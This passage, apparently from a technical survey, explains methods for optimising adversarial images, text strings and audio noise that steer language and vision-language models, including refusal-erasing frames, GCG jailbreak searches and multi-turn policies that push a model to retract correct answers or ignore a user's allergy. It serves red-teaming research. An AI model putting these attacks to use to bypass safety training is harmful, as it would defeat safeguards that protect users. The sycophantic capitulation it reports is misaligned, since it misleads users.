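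Copying a prompt seems much harder than forcing a fixed sentence. On the same model and at the same limit of 4/255, the group's fixed-sentence image succeeded 94% of the time, while Prompt Matching failed on every question. The scores are also rough because the test has only 20 questions, so each counts for five percentage points. A score of 17 out of 20 has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The test covers one false fact on one model.

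### Evil twins

The same approach works when the optimised input is text. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that could replace an ordinary prompt without changing the model's behaviour. They call a successful string an evil twin because it works like the original prompt but people can't read it.

They measure the difference between two prompts by the answers each makes likely. For an original prompt q and a substitute x, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

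D(q‖x) = average of [log p(y | q) − log p(y | x)] over answers y drawn from the model's responses to q

It is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Nobody can average over all possible answers, so the researchers draw 100 from the model and average over those. The first term, log p(y | q), doesn't depend on x, which means that the search can ignore it. What remains is to maximise

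Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

This is maximum likelihood, which finds the prompt that makes the 100 sampled answers most probable. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss for hard targets. The samples avoid the problem in the Washington example because they include unlikely answers about as often as the model gives them. Soft-target cross-entropy minimises the same kind of divergence one token at a time. In that example, the plain model's loss of 0.273 is the sum of 0.232, which no input can remove, and a KL divergence of 0.041.

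Melamed's group searched with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to suggest token replacements and then tests them. They ran it on 100 prompts from Alpaca with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked it to write a prompt that could have produced them.

GPT-4's prompts read well but often missed details. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The optimised string was a jumble of word fragments around the words "aerate soil", with a divergence of 3.7. These divergences are differences of logarithms, so a typical answer to the original prompt was about 40 times less probable after the optimised string and about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. GPT-4's question probably did worse because it left out the word "two",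 so nothing in it limited the answer to two methods.

When the search started from GPT-4's prompt, it found a closer match than that prompt in 92% of cases, which mostly shows that the search can improve on a good start. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4's prompt in only 54% of cases. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the results more readable but usually moved them further from the original. The search also failed to get close for some prompts.

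Finding an evil twin is easier than finding an image that has to change how a model answers any question, because the twin replaces one complete prompt and doesn't have to work alongside a user's text. For future work, Melamed and colleagues suggest using a person's past emails as examples to find a prompt that turns any topic into an email in that person's style, which would be Behaviour Matching with a text string.

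### How models process an evil twin

Melamed's group tested whether the strange tokens in evil twins were just padding around a few meaningful words by replacing tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word. This generally affected an evil twin's output more than the original prompt's, so the strange tokens do seem to matter. Shuffling the tokens hurt evil twins less than ordinary prompts on the Pythia models, but somewhat more on Mistral.

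Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied such strings on 17 open models with up to about three billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its evil twins would be made of recognisable words. This time they deleted tokens instead of replacing them. One token, often a punctuation mark at the end, usually had a much larger effect than the rest, and many tokens had hardly any effect. This fits poorly with the earlier result, but the two experiments used different models and changed the prompt in different ways, and nobody has yet settled which difference is responsible.

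The strings also contain more rare tokens than ordinary prompts, at least for the two models whose training text the researchers could check. The researchers suggest that models may have learned these tokens poorly, which could give the search a stronger signal.

A simple classifier given only a few activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, could tell evil twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy. The researchers also converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities and compared each twin with its original. In the chat-tuned models, the two were similar in the early layers, differed more in the middle ones and became similar again in the last few. The researchers had discarded strings with a divergence above 10, so this result applies to twins that work reasonably well. Two inputs can evidently produce similar answers from quite different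 activations, so matching the outputs does not determine the activations. A search can also target specific activations directly.

### Steering a model through a picture frame

Researchers with access to a model's activations can often change its behaviour by adding a fixed vector to them, a technique called steering. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) showed that a picture frame around a photograph can have much the same effect. One of their harmless examples makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, answer in the style of Shakespeare.

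They begin by finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to the style. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The model answers 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. It gives ten replies to each question under each prompt. GPT-4.1 mini then scores the replies, and the researchers keep a pair only if the trait appears in the right reply and both replies are coherent. They average the activations in each group and subtract:

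v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Both groups answer the same questions, so their subject matter largely cancels out and v mostly represents the style. Steering adds αv to the activations at one layer for every token of the reply, where α sets the strength. The Shakespearean persona uses layer 16 and α = 1.5. The target is the activations of this steered model, which the paper calls the oracle.

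The frame is 28 pixels wide on a 448 × 448 pixel canvas. It covers 60 of the 256 image tokens, and its pixel values can change by up to 32/255 from where they start. The software shrinks the user's photograph to fit inside the frame but doesn't otherwise change it. During the search, the frame is placed around 128 different photographs, each paired with a text question, because it has to work on photographs and questions not used in the search. The photograph is therefore part of the context here.

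### Why the loss has two parts

Let d be the difference between the activation the frame produces, h, and the steered model's activation, h*. Let v̂ be the steering direction scaled to length 1. The part of d that lies along v̂ has length v̂·d, and everything else is perpendicular to it. For the personas, Bissenali and colleagues minimise

[ (v̂·d)² + λ ‖d − (v̂·d)v̂‖² ] / ‖h*‖²

averaged over the chosen token positions. The first term measures how far the frame still is from producing the style. The second measures how much it has disturbed everything else. Setting λ to 1 would give plain squared error, since the two squares then add up to ‖d‖². For the Shakespearean persona λ is 0.1, so an error along the steering direction counts ten times as much as an equal error elsewhere.

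Before the search begins, the plain and steered models differ at the chosen layer only by the added vector, so the whole error is parallel. Suppose its square is 1, and a change to the frame halves the parallel gap, which reduces the square to 0.25, but also adds 0.001 in each of a thousand other directions. Plain squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, so the search would not favour the change. With a weight of λ = 0.1 on the other directions, the total falls to 0.35. Real models have thousands of such directions, and almost any change in pixels will disturb many of them.

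The researchers tested the loss on frames meant to stop three models from refusing harmful requests, which requires erasing a "refusal direction" instead of adding a style. They used StrongREJECT, a test that grades the usefulness of replies to such requests from 0 to 1. With plain squared error, the average score stayed at its starting value of 0.06, while the split loss raised it to 0.39. The refusal direction kept 81% to 82% of its strength with the plain loss and about 30% with the split loss. Leaving out the perpendicular term was no better. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doing so removed 98% of the direction, but 307 of 313 replies were empty. The exact value of λ mattered less. In a further test, all four values gave results well above the starting level.

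Plain squared error has nevertheless worked elsewhere. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, used it to optimise whole images on LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2. They gave the model two possible answers, one of them sycophantic, and measured how it divided probability between them. On LLaVA, an image meant to reduce sycophancy lowered the sycophantic answer's share from 69.1% to 39.3%, and the steering vector itself lowered it to 39.4%. An image meant to increase sycophancy raised the share only to 69.8%. Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*, made a single image for both models by minimising the sum of the distances to each model's steered activations. They report effects close to those of the vectors in most cases.

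Several differences could explain why the plain loss succeeded in VISOR. VISOR could alter the entire image, and it used layers and token positions chosen separately for each behaviour. Its test was also easier, because it measured a shift in probability between two given answers, which may not change what a model writes freely. SteeringFrames shows that plain squared error fails for a narrow frame and a particular behaviour, but not that it fails in general. It also overlooks VISOR when it describes earlier attacks on internal representations as stopping at the encoder.

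### Results across models and behaviours

Bissenali and colleagues score a frame by dividing its improvement over the unaltered frame by the improvement from steering the activations directly. A score of 100% means that the frame works as well as direct steering. They also made sound clips for audio models, to be played before the user speaks. Three language models judged the same replies, with the following results.

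| Input and behaviour | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean frame | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Shakespearean clip | 26% | 16% | 16% |
| Gen Z slang frame | 132% | 175% | 139% |
| Gen Z slang clip | 51% | 67% | 63% |
| Flattering frame, mean of three models | 67% | 41% | 47% |

The Shakespearean and slang tests used 200 new instructions on one vision model and one audio model. All three judges agree that the frames worked well and the clips worked less well. They disagree considerably about flattery, so a 20-point gap between two methods there may be due more to the choice of judge than to the methods.

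Scores above 100% show that an imperfect copy of a written prompt can outscore the prompt itself. The prompt's score is therefore a strict upper limit only for an image that copies the prompt exactly, although Bailey's group calls it an upper limit for Prompt Matching.

The style can also make the answer less useful. With the Shakespearean frame, a user who shared a photograph of a doughnut and asked where to buy one like it got a grand sentence about an establishment in a city where "our kindred" once lived. Another reply mentioned the user's "phantasmagoric frame". Such replies raise the persona scores. A relevance check like the one Zhang and colleagues applied to their images would show how often users still get a usable answer.

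The same method can produce other behaviours if the direction is changed. Frames that erase the refusal direction raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.05 to 0.39 on nine vision models, and clips raised it from 0.02 to 0.31 on three audio models. A frame that adds the refusal direction made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse most ordinary questions about pictures, which cut its accuracy on one standard set from 81.5% to 1.5%. To test whether this frame acts through the refusal direction, the researchers held the model's activations along that direction at their usual level. Accuracy on a mixed set of questions recovered from 4.2% to 57.8%, compared with 65.6% before the attack. Holding activations along a random direction instead raised accuracy only to 13.8%.

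Matching activations also avoids a weakness of the opening phrases that many attacks use as hard targets, which is that a model can produce the phrase and then refuse. Gemma-3-12B did this, and its StrongREJECT score was 0.06 with the phrase as the target, compared with 0.32 with the activation target. But on Qwen2.5-VL-7B the phrase worked better, with a success rate of 74% on a second benchmark, compared with 39% for the activation target. The steered model's next-token probabilities would be a stronger output target than an opening phrase, and comparing activation matching with that target would show whether the advantage comes from the activations themselves.

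A frame must be trained separately for each model, with access to its weights. Training can also make the frame robust to mild compression and blur. Because a steering direction is an average over many replies, it works better for producing a general style or tendency than an exact sentence or a particular false fact.

### Matching what an audio encoder hears

A search can also stop earlier, at the encoder that converts sound for the language model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, looked for one quiet noise that makes Qwen2-Audio hear a chosen phrase whatever the user says. They had a speech synthesiser say the phrase, ran the recording through the encoder and stored its output, which is a vector for each short stretch of sound. The search then adds the noise δ to many recordings x and minimises

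(1/L) Σₜ [1 − cos(E(x + δ)ₜ, Hₜ)]

where E is the encoder, H is the stored output and L is the number of vectors. The cosine compares directions and ignores length. The loss is zero when every vector points the same way as its counterpart in the target recording. No sample of the noise can exceed 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sound is 1.

The researchers trained one noise for each of three phrases and tested it on a thousand recordings from each of three speech collections that had not been used in training. A test succeeded if the model's transcript matched the phrase, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. The average success rates were 92.6% and 91.5% for two short sentences, and 72.8% for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", even though alternative spellings of the name counted. Random noise of the same loudness never succeeded.

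The method needs no gradients from the language model, which is useful to an attacker when a closed product contains an open encoder. It used half as much memory as a search through the whole system and ran 3.7 times as fast. Ziv's group doesn't report how often the noises from the slower search succeeded, so the comparison covers only memory and speed.

The audio target comes from the same encoder as the input, so at least one sound, the synthesised recording, is certain to produce it. The similar approach that failed for images tried to make an image's tokens equal the embeddings of written words, which no image was certain to produce. The closest equivalent for images would be to match the encoder's output for a picture of written words. That would not have helped on the models that Zhang's group attacked, which could not read even plain black text on a white background.

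Encoder targets are far more limited than a steered model's activations. A Shakespearean frame changes how the model answers the user's question, whereas the noise replaces the question, because the loss pushes every vector towards the target recording. Even if the phrase were an instruction to speak French, the model would no longer receive the question it was supposed to answer. The tests also show only that the model transcribes the phrase, not that an assistant would act on it.

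### What copying a prompt cannot do

Zhang and colleagues object that Prompt Matching cannot produce behaviour that no prompt elicits. Besides their results for French and Spanish, they show that MiniGPT-4 refuses a written request to talk like a fictional character but talks like that character when given an altered image.

The objection is right in principle, but "no prompt" is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, since they tried only one wording for each property. Prompt Matching can use a much longer prompt, perhaps with a dozen questions already answered in French, because the prompt is only used to compute the targets and doesn't have to fit inside the attack. If an instruction fails, it makes sense to try better prompts before giving up on the method.

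Steering avoids the problem only partly. The steered model needs no special prompt while it produces the targets, and raising α can make a trait stronger than the prompt did. But the persona directions come from replies to system prompts that ask for the trait, so if no prompt brings out the trait at all, there are no examples of it to average. The refusal direction doesn't have this limitation, since the researchers found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

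The choice of target therefore depends mainly on what the tester can already obtain: written answers, a prompt that works, a steering direction or a recording.

| Type of target | What it requires | What it can express | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite text | An answer for each context; gradients through the whole model | Anything someone can write out, including behaviour the model doesn't show on request | Behaviours that change few answers in the available contexts; opening phrases that the model then abandons |
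| Probabilities from a prompted model | A prompt that works; gradients through the whole model | Whatever the prompt achieves, including consequences nobody wrote down | Behaviours that no available prompt elicits; tight pixel limits |
| Sampled answers to one prompt | About 100 answers; gradients through the whole model | The range of answers to that prompt | Rare answers missing from the sample; cases where the token search gets stuck |
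| Activations of a steered model | A steering direction; access to activations and gradients | Styles, traits and refusal, with adjustable strength | Exact wording and specific facts; replies that keep the style but lose the answer |
| Output of an audio encoder | A recording of the phrase; gradients through the encoder only | Anything a person could say to the model | Behaviours that depend on the user's own words |

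## Searching for the input

Once the targets are ready, the rest is an optimisation problem. Bailey and colleagues look for the image x that minimises the sum

Σ L(M(x, c, B(c)), B(c)) over all contexts c in C

where L is again the cross-entropy, and M also takes B(c) as an input because of teacher forcing. One image has to serve every context, so a change that makes it worse for one question is still worth making if the total falls. A tester who wants some contexts to count for more can include several copies of them, as Bailey's group did with the repetition requests in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

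### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the best image, so the search starts from some picture and improves it in small steps. Each step of projected gradient descent has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of contexts at random from the training set.
2. Run the model on the current image with each context, using teacher forcing, and add up the losses.
3. Compute the gradient g of that sum with respect to the pixels.
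4. Move the pixels against the gradient, so that x becomes x − ηg, where η is the learning rate.
5. Project, which means moving every pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Each step uses a batch of instructions, because using all 52,000 Alpaca instructions would mean running the model 52,000 times for one small change to the image. A batch gives a rougher estimate of the gradient, but the errors from different batches tend to cancel out over many steps.

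Projection is simple when the limit applies to each pixel separately. With a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can end up anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. If a step takes it to 0.56, projection moves it back to 0.53. A pixel that starts at 0 can only become brighter, because pixel values can't be negative.

The learning rate needs tuning. To force a fixed sentence, Bailey's group used 0.03 for whole images and 3 for small patches. Prompt Matching also used 3. A rate this large can work for pixels that range from 0 to 1, presumably because the gradient it multiplies is tiny for any single pixel. Other attacks use only the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel by the same amount at each step.

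Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the optimised values need rounding. Bailey's group rounded once, after the search. Rounding after every step would undo any change smaller than half a unit, and the image might never change. If the starting pixel values and the maximum change per pixel are whole numbers, rounding can't push a pixel over its limit. But the small changes from rounding can still stop some images from producing the behaviour, so the final test has to use the rounded version.

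The last image is not always the best, so the software saves copies, called checkpoints, during the run. The checkpoint that performs best on the validation contexts is kept. For the fixed sentence, each run took up to 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### A toy case

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the model's output is right whenever the score

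2x₁ − x₂ + b

is positive. The number b stands for the context, and there are three contexts, with b = −1, −1.5 and −2.5. The starting image is (0.5, 0.5). Its scores are −0.5, −1 and −2, so the output is wrong in every context. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ improves all three scores, and the budget determines how far each pixel can go.

| Budget | Best permitted image | Score, b = −1 | Score, b = −1.5 | Score, b = −2.5 | Contexts satisfied |
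|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right output, which is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). At the start, the losses add up to 4.41 and the gradient is (−4.47, 2.23). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives about (0.95, 0.28). Under a budget of 0.2, projection moves this to (0.7, 0.3), which is already the best permitted image, with a total loss of 3.18. Under a budget of 0.4, only x₁ exceeds the limit, so projection gives (0.9, 0.28), which barely satisfies the context with b = −1.5. Further steps lower x₂ to 0.1, where the total loss is 2.17.

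No permitted image satisfies the context with b = −2.5, because 2x₁ − x₂ can't exceed 2. Yet this context supplies 39% of the gradient at the start, more than either of the others, because the cross-entropy gradient is largest where the model is most wrong. This does no harm here, since the same change to the image reduces the loss on all three contexts. In a real model, an impossible example could change the image in ways that increase the loss on the other examples.

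In the toy case, anyone can work out what is impossible, whereas a failed search on a real model leaves open whether a larger budget would have helped. The toy case is also too simple for a behaviour like answering in French, because the model is linear and the image adds the same amount to the score in every context, as in Elsayed's argument about frames.

### Which pixels the search may change

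Besides the budget, Bailey's group varied which pixels the search could change, to represent attackers with different amounts of control.

| Constraint | What the search may change | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Every pixel, to any value | A user attacks their own assistant and can upload anything |
| Whole image with a budget | Every pixel, by at most ε | The image has to pass for an ordinary picture, so that somebody gives it to an assistant |
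| Fixed patch | A square in a known position | The attacker controls one part of a web page that the assistant sees in a screenshot |
| Moving patch | A square whose position varies | The attacker doesn't know where on the screen the square will appear |

For a moving patch, the software puts the square in a new random position for each image in the batch. The gradient then averages over many positions as well as many questions, so the position in effect becomes part of the context. The same method can prepare an image for other unpredictable changes, such as compression. Random placement makes the search considerably harder. A fixed patch covering 7% of the image was enough to force the sentence almost every time, while a moving patch had to cover about half of it.

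Optimised images usually look like noise, but several of the moving patches contained readable words, including "guide" and "download", from the target sentence, which told the user to download a guide. One patch had a downward arrow, perhaps standing for a download, and what looked like the Windows logo. Another feature resembled a creature's face. Such features did not appear in the fixed patches or the unconstrained images.

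Bailey's group suggests that a moving patch cannot rely on quirks of the network that depend on exact position, so it has to use features that the model interprets the same way anywhere in the picture. This is plausible, because the vision encoder cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares. Moving the patch a few pixels changes where the grid cuts it, which would break up a fine pattern of noise but leave a large letter recognisable. It is less clear that the model reads the words as text, since the models that Zhang's group attacked, including a version of LLaVA, couldn't read even plain printed words. Painting over the words and retesting the patch would show how much they matter, but Bailey's group does not report such a test.

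### Why text needs a different search

A text search can only replace whole tokens. For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token, and finding the exact effect of each requires running the model.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known answer, GCG, the method behind the evil twins. It represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every number in the list, including the zeros. If g is that gradient at one position, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token v is

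change in loss ≈ g_v − g_a

The estimate is accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and then measures the loss of some of the shortlisted replacements exactly. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the string.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
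3. Pick a number of replacements at random from all the shortlists. Each one changes a single token.
4. Run the model on each candidate string to find its exact loss.
5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Shortlists of 256 tokens reduce the 640,000 possible replacements to 5,120. If the search tests 512 of them, it needs 512 runs of the model to change one token, whereas a single gradient step can change every pixel of an image. The published algorithm keeps the best candidate even if its loss is higher than before, which may help it escape local minima.

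GCG is very similar to an older method, AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. In a test of making Vicuna-7B output exact strings, this difference raised the success rate from 25% of targets with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG. Two methods that treat tokens as continuous quantities, PEZ and GBDA, never succeeded.

To find one string that works with many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients and losses over the requests, so the objective is a sum over contexts, as in Behaviour Matching. They start with one request and add the next only when the string works on all the current ones, because optimising for every request from the start might make no progress on any of them. Bailey's group ran GCG with 32 tokens on the behaviours it had forced with images, and the images generally did better.

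### Stronger text searches

Projected gradient descent can also work on text if the search temporarily allows mixtures of tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a method that assigns each position in the string non-negative weights over the vocabulary, which add up to 1. After each gradient step, a projection restores those two conditions and tends to set many weights to zero. Another projection limits how evenly the weights can spread over different tokens. Both bring the mixture at each position closer to a single token. This matters because the final string must consist of real tokens, and a good mixture may become a bad string when the search rounds it off.

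Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, usually testing each under its own conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 of them under the same conditions. Their software library uses the Behaviour Matching objective with text in place of the image. It searches for a string, placed between a given beginning and end, that minimises the summed loss over inputs that each have their own target. The comparison used 15 harmful requests and four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination. Each run was limited to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run uses. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision, so it would need at least a quarter of an hour to use that many on one request.

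They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. Two variants of GCG did best, with PAL averaging a rank of about 3 and MAC about 3.5, compared with 4.5 for GCG itself. PAL slightly changes how GCG picks its candidates, and MAC combines each gradient with those from earlier steps. PEZ and GBDA did worse than most. Differences in rank of less than 1.48 could be chance, so PAL's lead over GCG is convincing but MAC's is not. Ranking the methods by actual success gave closely similar results (a correlation of 0.90). An auditor who runs only plain GCG and finds nothing has therefore not used the strongest search available.

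RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. Its average rank was about 5, almost as good as GCG's, which suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from testing many candidates exactly. The gradient is still useful, since PAL ranked about two places better than RAL on average. RAL needs no derivatives, but it does need the model's token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show.

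*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it by backpropagation, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then measures the exact loss of every candidate it considers, so a poor prediction can only weaken the shortlist.

The starting point and the target can matter as much as the algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif added several published changes to the MAC search on one model and tested the resulting strings on 100 new requests. Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Median success rose by more than half when the target was a reply from a version of the model that no longer refused, instead of the usual agreeable opening. Bailey's group named a similar target as ideal but then used an opening phrase instead. Starting from a handwritten prompt more than doubled the median, although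 results then varied more between runs.

Melamed and colleagues also found that the starting point matters when searching for evil twins. In 90% of cases, searches that began with GPT-4's guess came closer to the original prompt than searches that began with arbitrary tokens. Limiting the search to common English tokens did no harm, as the limited search did better in 56% of cases and the unlimited one in 43%.

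### AI agents that design the search

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents invent search algorithms. The main agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published methods with their results. It then repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the results to write the next one.

One test uses a harmless task to isolate the quality of the search. A method must find a 15-token input that, on its own, makes the model output ten randomly chosen tokens, using at most 10^17 operations. Because the tokens are random, they have no meaning for a method to exploit. The researchers compared the agent's methods with 25 published ones, after an automatic tuning program had tried 100 settings for each. The agent had beaten all of them by its sixth method, and its 82nd had about a tenth of their best loss. Its methods also kept their lead on new targets, whereas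 tuning helped the published methods mainly on the targets used for tuning.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of existing methods, and few of the ideas were new. In a separate run where the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection.

The test also has an easy solution, which is to ask the model to repeat the ten tokens. The input has room for them and a short instruction, but GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, was the only agent to find this solution. A search that replaces one token at a time will probably miss it, because the request works only when most of its tokens are in place. A failed search may therefore have missed an input that a person would have tried first.

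### One text for many images

A text attack on a vision-language model may have to work with any picture the user supplies, so the picture becomes part of the context. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) study this case in *GhostPrompt*. For example, someone might publish a useful prompt for describing photographs, with extra text at the end that makes the model give a fixed reply whatever the photograph shows.

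Adding up losses over a set of training pictures is the obvious approach. Zeng's group instead makes the pictures harder during the search. For a text t, a picture v and a change to the picture δ, it solves

min over t of the average over v of [ max over δ of L(v + δ, t) ]

Most steps of the search keep the picture fixed and change the text to make the target reply more probable. At regular intervals, another step changes the picture's pixels to make that reply less probable. The text then has to work despite the altered picture, which should make it less dependent on details of the original. The altered pictures are used only for training, so the attacker never has to show them to anyone.

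The search represents the text as a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. At each step, the Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the scores and applies a softmax, which gives a mixture of tokens that gradients can pass through. Every position can change at once, and at the end the search takes the highest-scoring token in each row. One further term in the loss favours fluent text, and another favours text whose internal representation resembles that of harmless instructions.

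With 20 training pictures, the text produced the chosen reply on 57% to 64% of new pictures for MiniGPT-4, 54% to 61% for BLIP-2, 47% to 55% for InstructBLIP and 32% to 36% for LLaVA. These ranges cover four target replies and two collections of photographs. The targets "too late" and "This image is in black", which the model would hardly produce by chance, did nearly as well as "Yes", which a model will sometimes say anyway when asked whether a picture contains a bicycle. Zeng's group reports that the search took about 70% less time than rival methods that use gradients.

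The researchers credit the altered pictures for much of the success. A search with 1,000 ordinary training pictures levelled off at a lower success rate, so variety alone does not explain the result. The extra loss terms also explain little of it, since removing them lowered success on MiniGPT-4 with the "Yes" target only from 62% to 56%, still far above the 36% for GCG with its gradients summed over several pictures. The remaining possible causes are the altered pictures and the use of token mixtures.

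Token mixtures did poorly in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, but that comparison measured how low a search could get the loss for one request, while GhostPrompt's test measured success on new pictures. A search that reaches a slightly higher loss in training can still produce a text that works more widely. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that text remains well short of the near-perfect success possible with images, which they attribute to text being discrete.

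### Language models that propose inputs

All of these searches start afresh for each target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a language model to read a desired answer and write a prompt that would produce it. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the model can handle each new target in the time it takes to write a few prompts.

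They trained this investigator in three stages. They first collected ordinary prompts, had the target model answer them, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. This takes advantage of how much easier it is to answer a prompt than to work backwards from an answer. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each desired answer, and they used Direct Preference Optimization to train it to favour the prompts that made the answer more probable.

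At that point it tended to rely on one trick, which was asking the model to repeat the answer. In the last stage, the researchers therefore trained further investigators with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log p_earlier(x | y)

where x is the prompt, y the desired answer and λ the strength of a penalty for prompts that earlier investigators would have written. One target was the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic". With the penalty, an investigator stopped asking for repetition and wrote the beginning of a J. K. Rowling quotation that the phrase completes.

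The prompts are readable because the training also rewards natural text. With suitable weights on the rewards, the ideal investigator would choose each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | y), the probability of the prompt given the answer y. A behaviour can also be specified by a description instead of an exact answer. One model then writes an answer that fits the description, and another searches for a prompt that produces it.

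Each of these prompts is for one target and doesn't have to work alongside a user's own words. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of finding one input for many contexts. In one of its tasks, a model has answered a factual question correctly, and a second model, called the policy, plays a user who tries to make it retract its answer. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open. After two angry messages from the policy, it apologised and named Alexander Zverev instead.

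Their method, EMBER, trains the policy by reinforcement learning. For each conversation, the policy writes 32 different messages, and the target model replies to each one. A program or another model gives each result a reward r, and the training compares it with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Messages with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. In the two-turn version, the policy writes another message after seeing the reply, and the reward depends on the whole conversation. Only the policy's own words count in the update. The researchers had to penalise repetition, since the policy otherwise sent the same message twice. Having the policy name a strategy before writing each message raised success in one test from about 40% to almost 80%.

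The other tasks were to make the model forget a preference the user had mentioned and to make it produce harmful statements. The table gives the average success rate over five target models. "Trained on past chats" refers to a model that learned to guess prompts from answers, as in the first stage of Li and colleagues' method.

| Method | Withdraws a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Harmful statements |
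|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test questions | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained policy | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Trained on past chats | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues summarise their results as 45%, 19% and 77%, averaging the better version of EMBER for each model. A second turn helped only with forgotten preferences. They describe EMBER as the most successful approach overall, but the existing questions did better on forgotten preferences, where EMBER beat them only on the two largest models. That test had just 20 conversations.

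For the withdrawn answers, the researchers trained the policy on the same 73 questions they used to measure success, so these are not results on held-out contexts. However, the method did find something general, since policies trained on a single question still succeeded on about 30% of the whole set on average. Against Llama 3.1, the policy always sent some version of a short message telling the model that it was wrong and should admit it, which is close to a single input that works in many contexts.

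If the search doesn't use gradients, the tester doesn't need the target model's weights, and the target only has to run forwards, which takes less memory than computing derivatives. A small model can also test a much larger one. The policy had 4 billion parameters, and the largest target had 32 billion. The reward can be any judgement that a program or another model can make, so nobody has to write out the required answers. In the task about forgotten preferences, one successful input was a request for easy seafood recipes after the user had mentioned a shellfish allergy, and the target suggested garlic butter shrimp.

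A closed model may still not provide everything these methods use. The method from Li's group needs the probability of the desired answer, and EMBER used the probability of an admission such as "I made a mistake" as the reward for withdrawn answers. For forgotten preferences, EMBER needed only the text of the replies. These methods can also require many queries. Three passes over 73 questions, with 32 messages each, is about 7,000 messages for one behaviour on one model. The model trained on past chats needed 140,000 conversations, though a tester could reuse it for other behaviours.

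Language models also search a narrower range of inputs than GCG does. As Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, a language model can find only inputs it would write itself, whereas GCG can find strings that no person or model would write. EMBER narrows the range further, because each policy tends to converge on one successful pattern. Policies that were each trained on a different single question converged on different patterns, so a tester can train several policies to find several weaknesses.

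## Measuring whether the behaviour was reproduced

Because of teacher forcing, a search can reach a low loss and still produce a useless input. The tester therefore gives the finished input to the model with held-out contexts and has it generate complete replies. The success rate is the share of these replies that a scoring rule counts as successes. Different rules can give very different success rates for the same replies.

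### Scoring fixed text

Under exact match, a reply succeeds only if it equals the target, usually ignoring spaces at either end. A required-substring rule accepts any reply that contains the target. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the reply into the target. The table shows all three applied to the target "The library closes at six."

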